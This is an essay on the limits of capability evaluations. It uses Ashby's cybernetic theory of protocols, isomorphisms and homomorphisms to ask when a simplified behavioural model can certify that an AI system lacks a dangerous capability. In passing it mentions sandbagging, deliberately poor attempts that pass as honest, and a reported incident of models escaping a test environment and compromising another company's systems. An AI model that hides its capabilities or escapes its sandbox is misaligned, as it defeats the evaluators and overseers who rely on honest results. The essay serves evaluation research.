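# Whether simplified behavioural models can certify that an AI system lacks a capability

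## What it means to say that a system lacks a capability

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do. An evaluator gives the system a finite set of tasks, records its responses and scores them by fixed rules. The tasks and rules together make up an evaluation suite. Researchers use these suites to compare systems and track progress. Developers also use them to check safety before releasing a language model, a program that produces text and computer code in response to written input. For example, they test whether the model could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon.

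*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual routine. Evaluators list the ways in which a system could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, and try to get the system to do the tasks. If it succeeds, this triggers some action, such as holding back the release. If not, no action follows, on the implicit assumption that a system probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy if the evaluators could not get a good performance from it. This approach is appealing because a developer who can show that a system is unable to do something need not show that it would refrain from doing it. But the approach infers that a system cannot do something from the fact that it did not, and whether that inference holds depends on what "cannot" means.

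What it means to lack a capability also depends on what counts as the system. An evaluator may test the bare model, or the model together with its standing instructions, tools and scaffold (the surrounding program that feeds it inputs and carries out its commands). These can differ greatly in what they can do, so anyone claiming that a system lacks a capability needs to specify what the system includes.

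### From a record to a behavioural model

An evaluation produces a table in which each row records an input, the setting (which tools, how many attempts, how much computing time), the output and the score. The table covers only the inputs the evaluators tested, but in a safety evaluation they want to know how the system responds to other inputs too. To learn about those, they have to treat the table as a behavioural model, meaning a simplified description of how the system responds to inputs in general.

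The crudest way to describe a system's capability is a percentage score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. The system will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real-world tasks don't come from a standard set, so the score may not predict how well it does on them.

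A richer kind of model describes the system and the task separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on a tradition, going back to psychological testing, that treats a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks. The evaluator rates how demanding each task is, estimates the system's level from its scores, and compares the two to predict the result on a new task. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) gives the simple example of a maze-solving system whose "size" capability is the largest maze it can reliably solve. The evaluator can estimate that size from a few dozen mazes and use it to predict the result on every maze, including failure on all the large ones.

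Work on planning agents builds explicit behavioural models. The method in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) starts with every transition model (an account of which action leads from which state to which) that a given vocabulary can express. It then queries the agent and discards the models that conflict with the responses, ideally until one remains. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) proves that, under stated conditions, each capability in the learned model is realizable, meaning that the agent can carry it out through some sequence of low-level steps. This is a strong guarantee about the capabilities in the model, but realizability alone doesn't show whether the agent also has capabilities that the model omits, which are the ones that worry a developer making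 a safety decision.

### Presence and absence

Let a capability be the ability to do a kind of task under at least one combination of input and setting in a stated range R. Write D(x) for "the system does the task under combination x". The claims that a system has a capability and that it lacks one then differ in logical form: the first means that D(x) is true for some x in R, and the second that D(x) is false for every x in R.

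Presence: there is some x in R such that D(x).

Absence: for every x in R, not D(x).

One success inside R proves the presence claim. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction to the field from the think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. If that account is right, this one episode is enough to show that those models, with those tools, could do it.

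A list of n failures, by contrast, entails the absence claim only if the n tested cases include every case in R. If even one case remains untested, a second system could give the same outputs on every tested case and still do the task on the remaining one. The absence claim would be false of that system despite its identical record, so the record cannot entail the claim. An evaluator who wants the conclusion has to add a premise that excludes the second system. Testing every case in R is rarely possible, because a prompt of 100 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms.

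CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats this asymmetry as a core problem of evaluation. It cites GPT-4, which seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers built a suitable scaffold around it. More ordinary causes of failure are also common. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faults in the software that extracts the answer, and so treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. Philosophers and cognitive scientists make the same point by distinguishing competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the behaviour on a given occasion. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses this distinction to argue that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out a capability.

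According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), one success does not establish a capacity any more than one failure disproves it. Much of the apparent disagreement with CeSIA is over what counts as a capacity. A language model usually picks its output partly at random, so a success may be luck, whereas a capacity in the psychologist's sense has to be dependable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes possible from reliable success with two thresholds on the probability of solving a problem. Below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, success counts as statistically impossible. Above the higher one, the model solves the problem reliably. The wide band between them covers problems that the model solves sometimes.

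The relevant success threshold depends on the harm. If one working exploit is enough to cause the damage, saying that a system lacks the capability should mean that it cannot succeed even occasionally. If an attack needs twenty steps in a row and the system manages each step half the time, it will complete about one attempt in a million. A successful run proves that the system has the capability only if the run was scored correctly and the prompt didn't contain the answer. These are modest assumptions that an evaluator can check by examining that run, whereas a claim of absence depends on assumptions about all the runs that never took place.

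### One flaw, four ranges

A claim that a system lacks a capability is incomplete without a range, which is easy to overlook because the sentence sounds complete. An example is "this system cannot exploit a buffer overflow". A buffer overflow is a programming flaw that lets an overlong input spill into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who shapes the input well may use it to take control of the program.

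On the narrowest reading, the claim is about the deployed product, including the company's instructions, the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and perhaps a filter that blocks dangerous output. The claim may be true only because the filter works. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the standard philosophical comparison, a vase that is still fragile when packed in bubble wrap. Similarly, someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, gets the model without the filter. Evaluators can specify the user they have in mind. *FUSE* (2026), an evaluation suite for dangerous capabilities, specifies a person with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the domain, who can query a commercial service over many turns and has no laboratory. Even a perfect negative result for that user would not cover an expert who has the weights.

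If the user can choose the wording, the claim becomes that no prompt within some class gets an exploit out of the system. The evaluator then has to estimate the system's best performance across that class from the few prompts that somebody thought of. CeSIA cites research in which small changes to the format of the worked examples in a prompt changed performance by up to 76 percent.

Tools and repeated attempts can change the result even more. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and Barnett and Thiergart report that it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The model is now old, but its weights were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the scaffold and the extra attempts. Anyone who had assumed the 5% would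 hold in every setting would have been wrong by a factor of twenty. Repetition alone accounts for part of the increase. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

The widest of the four ranges includes modest fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how to argue that a system cannot do serious damage by cyberattack, uses fine-tuning to check whether evaluators got the system's best performance. This check can miss a capability if the example solutions suit the model badly or the training does not carry over to new cases. "Modest" also needs to be defined as a number of examples or an amount of computing time, because unlimited training could turn almost any model into a competent exploiter of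 buffer overflows, and almost no model could then be said to lack that capability.

If each range contains the one before it, absence over a wider range implies absence over a narrower one, but not the reverse. A developer therefore has a reason to test widely even when the product is narrow, though it is unsettled how widely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to match the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. It concedes that elicitation, the work of bringing out a system's best performance, has no natural stopping point because further improvement is always possible. For misuse by people, the effort such an actor would make at least limits the range. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this limit no longer applies when the worry is a system acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator brought out.

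### Harding and Sharadin on trying

Several evaluation researchers have adopted an analysis by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as the view that a machine-learning system has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at doing X if it "tried". The version in *Just aware enough* (2026) also requires the success to occur under some set of appropriate conditions. A model "tries" to do X, in this sense, when its output is best described as aiming at X, which doesn't require will or consciousness.

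Harding and Sharadin's analysis has three advantages. It requires reliability, which rules out luck. It separates competence from performance, so a system does not lose a capability because a prompt is badly worded. It also excludes coincidence, as when a model gives the right answer by doing something other than the task. For an evaluator, the analysis is most useful for interpreting failures. Suppose a system scores zero on 100 exploit tasks because it refused 90 and wrote defective exploits for the other ten. A system that wrote 100 defective exploits would get the same score. On this account the two records are very different evidence, because only a genuine attempt tests what would happen if the system tried, and the first system made only ten.

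The objection comes from the older literature on human abilities. The conditional analysis said that a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. A person in a coma might well raise an arm if they tried, but they cannot raise it because they cannot try. Later accounts replaced the conditional with a disposition to succeed when trying, and *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) shows that these inherit some of the same problems. The machine counterpart is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt in the range brings it to attempt an exploit, although its exploits would work if it did. This model has the capability under the conditional analysis, but under the definition with a range it lacks the capability over prompts and may well have it over fine-tuning. One can repair the conditional analysis by requiring that the attempt be open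 to the model in some way, but "open" then has to mean open under certain inputs and settings, so the repaired analysis also needs a range.

Excluding coincidental success causes another problem. A model that reproduces a memorised exploit, without any general skill at writing exploits, would not have the capability in the general sense, but the attack would still harm its target. For safety purposes, a claim that a capability is absent should cover the system's outputs, however they are produced. Harding and Sharadin's idea of trying is still useful for deciding which failures count, although a deliberately poor attempt can look just like an honest one.

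*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This makes capability easy to measure, but it also makes a claim that a system lacks a capability nearly useless outside the protocol, where attackers work.

### Which kinds of support certify

A certificate is evidence that, together with stated assumptions, either entails a claim or bounds the probability of wrongly accepting it. Support for the claim that a system lacks a capability comes in three strengths, and people call all three "showing that the system can't".

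Deductive proof is the strongest basis for saying that a system lacks a capability. A program that can output only the digits 0 to 9 cannot print an exploit written in letters, and no testing is needed to know this. Likewise, if R has 500 members and the system always gives the same output for the same input, failure on all 500 proves absence over R. Such a proof fully certifies absence, provided that its assumptions are true of the actual machine.

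A bound on a system's success rate is weaker than proof that no input works. If an evaluator draws 1,000 inputs independently from a stated distribution and the system fails on all of them, the success rate on that distribution is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This certifies the bound, but it certifies that the capability is absent only if absence means a rate below some threshold. A rate of 0.2% could still leave a vast number of working inputs, and an attacker will search for them rather than draw inputs at random. Very low rates also take many trials to demonstrate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that systems able to cause severe harm typically have to meet failure probabilities around 10^-9, which no known method can establish by testing from the outside alone. By the same calculation that gives 0.3%, it would take about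 three billion trials without a failure.

Most published negative results are of the weakest kind, evidence that lowers the probability that a system has the capability. The size of the reduction depends on the chance, m, that a capable system would have failed the whole suite anyway, which the record does not contain. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks it as likely as not that the system has the capability, and that an incapable system always fails. After a failure, the probability of the capability is m/(1 + m). If m is 20%, that is about 17%. If m is 90%, because the evaluators used one prompt and no tools, it is 47%, barely below the initial 50%. If m is 100%, the failure is no evidence at all. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) applies this sort of reasoning about credences to some scientists' recommendation that behaviour not be treated as evidence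 of a cognitive capability unless some theoretical feature justifies the inference. Anyone who holds that success would be no evidence for a capability must also accept that failure is no evidence against it, because independence works in both directions.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations do not provide strong evidence about the lack of capabilities. This is slightly too strong as a general claim, because the strength of the evidence varies with m, and they allow that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. But it describes current practice well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also finds that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

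Evidence of this last kind can certify absence only if someone can justify an upper limit on m. If m is known to be at most 5%, accepting the absence claim whenever a system fails the suite would wrongly clear at most one capable system in twenty, which is a bound on wrong acceptance in the sense of the definition. The list of failures can't justify that limit, because it would look the same whether m was 5% or 90%.

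## Isomorphic and homomorphic models of a machine

An evaluator who wants to conclude more than a list of failures supports must know how the list relates to the machine that produced it. The general theory of that relation comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) develops it from a problem in electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals, may apply any voltages or shocks to it, and must work out as much as possible about its contents. In one case Ashby mentions, a secret bomb-sight became defective, and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth returning for repair.

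A psychologist watching a rat in a maze is in much the same position, as is an evaluator testing a language model. *The limits of black box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "black-box" for evaluations based only on a system's inputs and outputs. The post describes them as the easiest to carry out and by far the most common.

### The protocol

Any real object has an indefinitely large number of possible inputs and outputs, so the experimenter has to choose which inputs to use and which outputs to observe. Ashby calls the resulting record a protocol, which lists the states of the input and output at each moment. In his example, the input can be α or β, the output can be f, g, h or j, and the experimenter records 17 pairs, beginning with αg, αj and αf.

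Ashby assumes for now that the output shows the complete state of the box. The first pair is αg and the next output is j, so under α the box went from g to j. The whole record contains 16 such transitions. The same pair always leads to the same next state (for example, αh leads to j all three times), so the experimenter can condense the record into a table of next states.

| Input | From f | From g | From h | From j |
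|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not observed | h | f |

Ashby concludes that, once the inputs and outputs are fixed, everything anyone can learn from the box is a re-coding of the protocol, "all that, and nothing more". The table, an average score, and a graph of scores against task difficulty are all re-codings. If an evaluator claims something that doesn't follow from the protocol, part of the claim comes from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the system was built or experience with similar systems. Ashby calls this borrowed knowledge. It may be sound, but it needs its own justification.

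The empty cell matters for absence claims because the experimenter never saw what β does when the box is at g. They can't find out by continuing, because nothing they do from f, h or j leads back to g. If the missing entry is one of the four known states, four different machines fit the protocol, and anyone who says that the box cannot go from g to h under β is guessing. Ashby calls a state like g inaccessible. His examples are an enemy mine that explodes under investigation and an animal that learns, which never returns to its untrained condition. A psychologist can use another animal of the same species instead. Evaluators of language models are better off, because they can start a fresh copy with identical weights as often as they like, but they still have to think of trying β at g.

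When a box doesn't give the same result every time, Ashby's experimenter can look for a missing variable, like the chemist who finds that a reaction becomes predictable once traces of chloride are taken into account, or can settle for regularity in the averages. For a language model that picks its words partly at random, an evaluator can treat the random numbers as a further input if they are accessible, or estimate success rates if they aren't.

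Hidden states cause more trouble. Ashby describes a box with a visible part, A, and a hidden part, Z. A shows a certain behaviour only if the input is α while Z is in state y, and Z is in state y only if the previous input was μ. An observer who can see Z explains the behaviour by the box's present state, while one who can't has to say that the box "remembers" μ. If an experimenter applies α ten thousand times but never applies μ first, the behaviour never appears, and nothing in the protocol shows that it could.

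### Isomorphism

Even a complete table does not determine the wiring of the box. Ashby cites Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many networks of electrical relays can produce any given behaviour. If the table shows the whole state, it determines the machine up to an isomorphism, which roughly means its pattern. A photographic negative and its print have the same pattern because squares stay squares and parallel lines stay parallel, even though light and dark are swapped.

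Ashby's best physical example compares a heavy wheel, turned through a spring and slowed by liquid, with an electrical circuit that has an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. With suitable values, the dial on the wheel and the meter on the circuit give identical readings for every sequence of inputs, so no test can tell the two systems apart if their middle parts are covered.

For machines with separate states, the definition is exact. Let T(s, i) be the state that follows state s under input i in one machine, and T′ the corresponding rule in another. The machines are isomorphic if there are one-to-one relabellings, p for the states and q for the inputs, such that for every s and i

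p(T(s, i)) = T′(p(s), q(i)).

Ashby illustrates this with two machines, M and N, that have four states and two inputs each. M has the following table:

| Input to M | From a | From b | From c | From d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | a | c | d | c |
| β | b | a | d | c |

N looks quite different:

| Input to N | From g | From h | From j | From k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | k | j | h | g |
| ε | k | h | g | g |

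We can find the relabelling by starting with a state that stays where it is. The only such state in M is a, under α, and the only one in N is h, under ε. So h must become a and ε must become α, which leaves δ to become β. Under β, M goes from a to b, and under δ, N goes from h to j, so j becomes b. Under α, M goes from b to c, and under ε, N goes from j to g, so g becomes c, which leaves k to become d. Applying these changes to all eight entries of N's table gives M's table exactly.

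An isomorphic model can show what a machine cannot do as firmly as what it can do. Once M is in c or d, both inputs only switch it between those two states, so no sequence of inputs can bring it back to a. Because N is isomorphic to M, we know without testing long input sequences on N that it can never return to h from g or k.

The drawback is that all eight entries have to be known. Ashby also warns that an isomorphism may hold only over a certain range. A strong enough input would snap the spring on the wheel, but the same input might only raise a voltage in the circuit.

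### Homomorphism

Nobody will ever fill in a complete table for a language model, so the useful question is what a simpler machine can represent. Ashby's answer is the homomorphism, which merges several states or inputs into one. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give a formal condition, which they take from Hartmanis and Stearns. It uses three mappings, h₁ for states, h₂ for inputs and h₃ for outputs, each of which may send many items to one. If O(s, i) is the output of the detailed machine and O′ that of the simple one, then for every s and i

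h₁(T(s, i)) = T′(h₁(s), h₂(i)) and h₃(O(s, i)) = O′(h₁(s), h₂(i)).

Running the detailed machine for one step and then merging its states must give the same result as merging the states first and then running the simple machine for one step.

A machine with five states and no change of input is enough to show what this demands.

| Present state | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | e | b | a | b | e |

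Suppose an observer can't distinguish state a from d, or b from e. To this observer, the machine's states are K (a or d), L (c) and M (b or e). The machine goes from a to e and from d to b, and both e and b are M, so K always leads to M. L leads to K, and M leads to M. The observer sees a regular machine with three states and never needs to know that there are five.

Another observer merges states a, b and c into P, and d and e into Q. The machine stays in P from b and c but goes to Q from a, so knowing that it is in P doesn't determine its next state. The same problem arises in Q, because d leads to P while e leads to Q. The merged machine therefore isn't determinate, and the merging isn't a homomorphism.

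This second observer might not notice if they watch the machine start from b many times but follow it from c for only one step, because every transition they record goes from P to P. They could easily report that the machine cannot leave P. One more step in the run from c would refute this, since the machine would go from a to e. A single contradiction in the record is therefore enough to show that a merging is bad, but the observer can't establish that it is good until the record includes every transition of the merged states.

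Ashby's fuller example also merges inputs. The machine has five states, four inputs and 20 transitions. Its states fall into two blocks, one containing a, b and c and the other containing d and e. Two of the inputs send every state into the first block, while the other two keep each state within its own block. Merging the states in each block and the inputs of each kind leaves a machine with two states, two inputs and four transitions.

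Evaluators routinely merge inputs. For example, when they score a system on "writing an exploit", they treat all the ways of asking for one as a single input and class each answer as a success or a failure. This would be a homomorphism if every wording led to the same class of answer. CeSIA reports sensitivity to prompt format, which is direct evidence that such merging can fail.

### The lattice of simplifications

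A machine usually has several valid simplifications. Ashby takes one with four states, in which a leads to b, b stays at b, and c and d lead to each other. There are 15 ways to group four states, counting the one that keeps them all apart, and six of them leave a determinate machine:

1. a, b, c and d all separate
2. a and b merged
3. c and d merged
4. a and b merged, and c and d merged
5. b, c and d merged
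6. all four merged

Some of these versions are simplifications of others. Merging a and b in number 3 gives number 4. Number 5 can't come from number 4, because it depends on the distinction between a and b, which number 4 has lost. The versions form a lattice, a diagram in which lines run down from each version to the simpler ones it yields directly, with the full machine at the top and a single state at the bottom. An observer using the single-state version can report only that the machine persists. Ashby places near the bottom a description of a whole economy as alternating between boom and slump.

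Moving down the lattice removes facts as well as detail. In number 1, c and d alternate forever. In number 3, they are a single state that leads to itself, so the alternation is lost and the machine seems to be at rest.

Ashby makes the point with a machine of five states, in which h and k lead to each other, l and j lead to each other, and m leads to l. The machine has two basins, which are sets of states that lead to the same final behaviour. From h or k, it alternates between those two states. From m, l or j, it ends up alternating between l and j. Merging h, j, k and l into a single state r, and renaming m as s, gives a valid homomorphism in which s leads to r and r stays at r. The simplified machine therefore has one basin and no cycle.

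A valid simplification supports some claims that a behaviour is absent from the full machine, but not others. Someone who knew only the simplified machine would say that it never ends up alternating between states. This is true of the simplified machine, but the full machine always ends up alternating. They would be right to say that the machine never returns to s once it has left, because nothing in the full machine leads back to m.

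Ashby sees no contradiction here, because the two statements refer to different systems. He also holds that a very large system has no unique behaviour apart from a given observer, since each observer may legitimately study a different simplification. This is sound advice about language, and it agrees with the demand that an evaluator specify what the system includes. It is less satisfactory for a safety decision, because if a released system attacks a network, the damage doesn't depend on which variables the evaluator chose to observe.

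### Odd, even and a list of products

Ashby argues that a simplification can be trusted even though it loses something, because knowledge can be partial and still complete in itself. The whole truth about multiplication covers every pair of numbers, but one small part of it, the rules for whether a product is even or odd, has only four facts.

| × | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Even |
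| Odd | Even | Odd |

He contrasts them with four others: 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 4 = 8, 4 × 2 = 8 and 4 × 4 = 16.

Each fragment has four entries, and all eight are true. Only the odd-and-even table covers every multiplication that can be stated in its own terms. Every whole number is even or odd, the table includes every combination, and each product is again even or odd, so it can be multiplied again using the same table. The list has no entry for 4 × 8, although 8 is one of its own results. The table is a homomorphism of multiplication because multiplying two numbers and then checking whether the product is even or odd gives the same result as looking up their kinds in the table.

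A machine might start with 3, 7 and 11 and be able only to multiply whole numbers it already has. The odd-and-even table proves that it will never produce an even number, even if nobody has tried a single product. The list cannot support a general conclusion like this. None of its four products is greater than 16, but it would be wrong to infer that no product ever is, since 4 × 8 is 32. Extending the list to every product of numbers up to 1,000 would only raise the largest product to 1,000,000, and the same inference would still be wrong.

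The odd-and-even table is certain because it follows from the rule of multiplication, again not from a list. Any two odd numbers have the form 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, and their product is 2(2mn + m + n) + 1, which is odd. Checking many products would make the pattern convincing but couldn't rule out an exception. Ashby's four listed products are all "even times even", so they contain no information about odd numbers.

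An evaluation suite resembles the list. However long it is, it has rows only for the prompts that somebody tried. Evaluators still tend to describe the results in the style of the odd-and-even table, with labels such as "fails at expert-level tasks". That label would work like "odd" only if all expert-level tasks in the stated range led to the same result. Labels based on maze size would work for the maze-solving system that Burden describes if it solved every maze up to its size limit and none above it. The label "opponents weaker than the champion" would not work for a chess program that beat the world champion and lost to certain amateurs, because it would cover both wins and losses. A score of 60% can't work this way either, because it is an average and doesn't specify the result on any particular question.

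A few claims that a system lacks a capability are as complete as the odd-and-even table. One is the claim about the program that can output only digits. The evaluator knows it from how the program is built, just as the mathematician knows about odd numbers from the rule of multiplication.

Completeness also determines what one can predict when parts are joined. Ashby shows that the behaviour of the whole follows from the full table of each box and the connections between the boxes. Properties seem to "emerge" when people predict from less than that. For example, ammonia and hydrogen chloride are gases that combine into a solid, which is surprising only to someone who knows nothing about them except that they are gases. Project Naptime's improvement on GPT-4 Turbo's benchmark score fits this account, since the new scaffold gave the model inputs that the original score didn't cover.

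### Models as shared simplifications

In ordinary use a model is seldom a homomorphism of the thing it represents, because it has features of its own. Ashby's example is a tin mouse, which can be a satisfactory model of a living mouse if one ignores the tin in one and the protein in the other. The two share a simplification, in that some homomorphism of the tin mouse is isomorphic to some homomorphism of the living one. The relation is symmetrical, so the living mouse is equally a model of the tin one. The higher the shared simplification is in the two lattices, the more realistic the model. Ashby asks to what degree the Rock of Gibraltar is a model of the brain, and a fair answer is that it is one to the extent that both persist.

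A tin mouse can't breed, but this doesn't show that living mice can't. The inability comes from the tin, which isn't part of the simplification that the two mice share. A behavioural model fitted to test results can have inabilities of its own in the same way. If it contains no transition for a prompt that nobody tried, we can't tell from that gap whether the system has it too.

### The good regulator theorem

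Conant and Ashby later argued that regulation requires a model. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. They describe a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The hunter's brain has to adjust for the bird's angle, the wind and the light so that the shot still hits. The title of their paper asserts that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

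The proof uses three sets: the states S of the system, the responses R of the regulator, and the outcomes Z. A state and a response together determine the outcome. The states occur with fixed probabilities, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), measures how scattered the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

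If a regulator in some state sometimes uses a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, z₂, then shifting a little probability from the response with the rarer outcome to the other makes the two outcomes more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. With only two outcomes, for example, a shift from 60% and 40% to 70% and 30% lowers it from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator already has the lowest possible entropy, so all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. We can therefore keep one response for each state and drop the rest. This leaves a function from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

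This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators, as Conant and Ashby acknowledge when they call the others "unnecessarily complex". *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the paper doesn't strictly show what its title claims, even in its own terms. The required function can also be trivial. If one response works in every state, a regulator that always gives that response counts as a model of the system, even though it merges all the states into one. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a critical commentary, calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

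Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copies the state to its output would count as modelling the system. He repairs the theorem in stages. If the regulator sees only some data X and aims to maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy, the simplest optimal regulator bases its response on the posterior distribution, meaning the probabilities of the system's states given X. This still doesn't show that the regulator computes those probabilities internally.

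Wentworth adds a second round of information. The regulator sees X, stores a summary of it, and only then learns which of many possible tasks it faces. Storage uses resources, so the summary should be as small as possible without hurting performance. Suppose that for any two different posterior distributions there is at least one task on which the best choices differ. The summary must then keep every difference between posteriors, because some task may need it, and drop everything else to save space. It must therefore be isomorphic to the posterior distribution. In this version "model" has a meaning most people would recognise, but the result requires four substantial conditions: the regulator chooses optimally, information arrives in stages, storage uses resources, and the set of tasks is rich enough.

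Virgo and colleagues instead say that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial. They define a regulator as good if there is a non-empty set of joint states of regulator and environment that contains only acceptable states and that the pair never leaves once inside. Exhibiting such a set proves an absence claim, namely that the pair, if started there, will never reach an unacceptable state. This requires knowing the rules by which both parts change, which a protocol usually does not provide.

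*Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?*, a LessWrong post, applies the theorem to evaluators. It treats an evaluator as a regulator that tries to produce "pass" when a system has some property and "fail" when it doesn't. On this view, evaluations must become more complicated as the systems do. Programming tests already include partial models of a developer's working environment, and tests for physical tasks may become full physics simulations. To test for honesty, an evaluator needs a partial model of the AI system itself, including how it stores beliefs and turns them into actions.

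A commenter replied that they didn't see the connection. They argued that hidden properties are hard to measure in every science, and that the remedy is to measure simple things and validate them extensively, for example by changing the prompt and the setting and checking that the result stays the same. They didn't expect capability evaluations to become vastly harder, because many skills are easy to verify and because they considered sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the system) solvable. These checks are good practice. In Ashby's terms, they test whether a merging of inputs is consistent. They can show that it is inconsistent, but they can't show that it is consistent for untried inputs.

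The commenter is mostly right about the theorem. Let S be whether the system has the capability, R the verdict, and Z whether the verdict is correct. The original theorem then implies only that the best verdict depends on S, and it assumes the evaluator can already see S. It also measures success by how low the entropy of Z is, so an evaluator who is always wrong gets the best possible score, zero. In Wentworth's version with incomplete data, the verdict depends on the probability of S given the test record. It follows that a capable and an incapable system with identical records receive the same verdict, but this can be shown without a theorem.

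His final version has a more practical use. Evaluators often write a report before anyone knows which decisions it will inform. One reader may have to decide whether to release the system publicly, another whether to share its weights or allow fine-tuning, and each decision may depend on a different probability. A bare "pass" would omit information that some readers need, so the report should include the evaluator's probabilities and how uncertain they are.

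None of this makes the verdict correct. The repaired theorem shows that, under its conditions, a regulator that succeeds has a model. An evaluator has a behavioural model but no assurance that relying on it will succeed, and the theorem has no converse that would provide that assurance.

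## Which claims carry over from a simplified model to the system

A homomorphism can sometimes certify that a system lacks a capability, even though it usually discards something about the machine it simplifies and might have discarded that capability. If certification required an isomorphic model, which keeps every state and transition, there would be little point in modelling a language model. The only isomorphic model anyone is likely to have is a second copy, which is no easier to understand than the first.

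A simplified model can show that a system lacks a capability without being isomorphic to the system, as long as the simplification can't have discarded that capability. For example, the odd-and-even table for multiplication discards everything about the numbers except whether they are odd or even, but it still proves that multiplying odd numbers never gives an even one.

### Two locks with the same record

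The first lock works. Its keypad has ten keys, 0 to 9. The lock opens as soon as someone presses 4, 7 and 2 in a row, and then it stays open. In state A it has received no part of the code, in B the last key was 4, and in C the last two keys were 4 and 7.

| Key | From A | From B | From C | From open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | B | B | open |
| 7 | A | C | A | open |
| 2 | A | A | open | open |
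| Any other | A | A | A | open |

The second lock has the same keypad and electronics, but it is jammed because the motor that draws back its bolt has burnt out. When someone completes the code, the bolt doesn't move and the lock returns from C to A. It therefore has only the states A, B and C, and is closed in all three.

A tester who can't see inside the locks tries 1-2-3, 9-9-9, 4-7-1 and several hundred other sequences on each one, but never presses 4, 7 and 2 in a row. Both locks stay closed. The tester condenses each lock's record into a sample model, which contains only observed behaviour. Each model has one state, "closed", and every key leads back to it.

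This model is a homomorphism of the jammed lock because it merges A, B and C into "closed", and every key leads from each of those states to one of the three. The model has one state where the lock has three, so the two aren't isomorphic, but it still certifies that the lock never opens, whatever keys anyone presses and for however long. A model therefore doesn't have to be isomorphic to a system to certify that the system lacks a capability.

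For the working lock, the same model is not a homomorphism. Pressing 2 leads from A to A but from C to "open", so the result depends on whether the lock is in A or C, which the model does not distinguish. A correct model that merges these states needs two possible steps from "closed" under key 2, one back to "closed" and one to "open".

Ashby would have his observer reject such a merging and look for finer distinctions until the machine was predictable again. Computer scientists often keep the merging and list both next states as possible. The result is an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the system can do and perhaps more. They can still use it to prove that some things won't happen, although it no longer predicts what will. For example, in the working lock's over-approximation, the only step from "closed" to "open" is under key 2, so nobody can open the lock if the 2 key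 is missing.

### The preservation proof

The general argument is short. Let h assign a state of the model to every state of the system, and let some of the model's states carry a mark that stands for doing the task. The proof needs three conditions:

1. The model covers every state in which the system may start and every input in the stated range.
2. The model includes every transition. If an input in the range can take the system from s to t, the corresponding input can take the model from h(s) to h(t).
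3. The merging does not hide the capability. If the system does the task in state s, then h(s) has the mark.

If no run of the model reaches a marked state, the system does not do the task under any sequence of inputs in the range.

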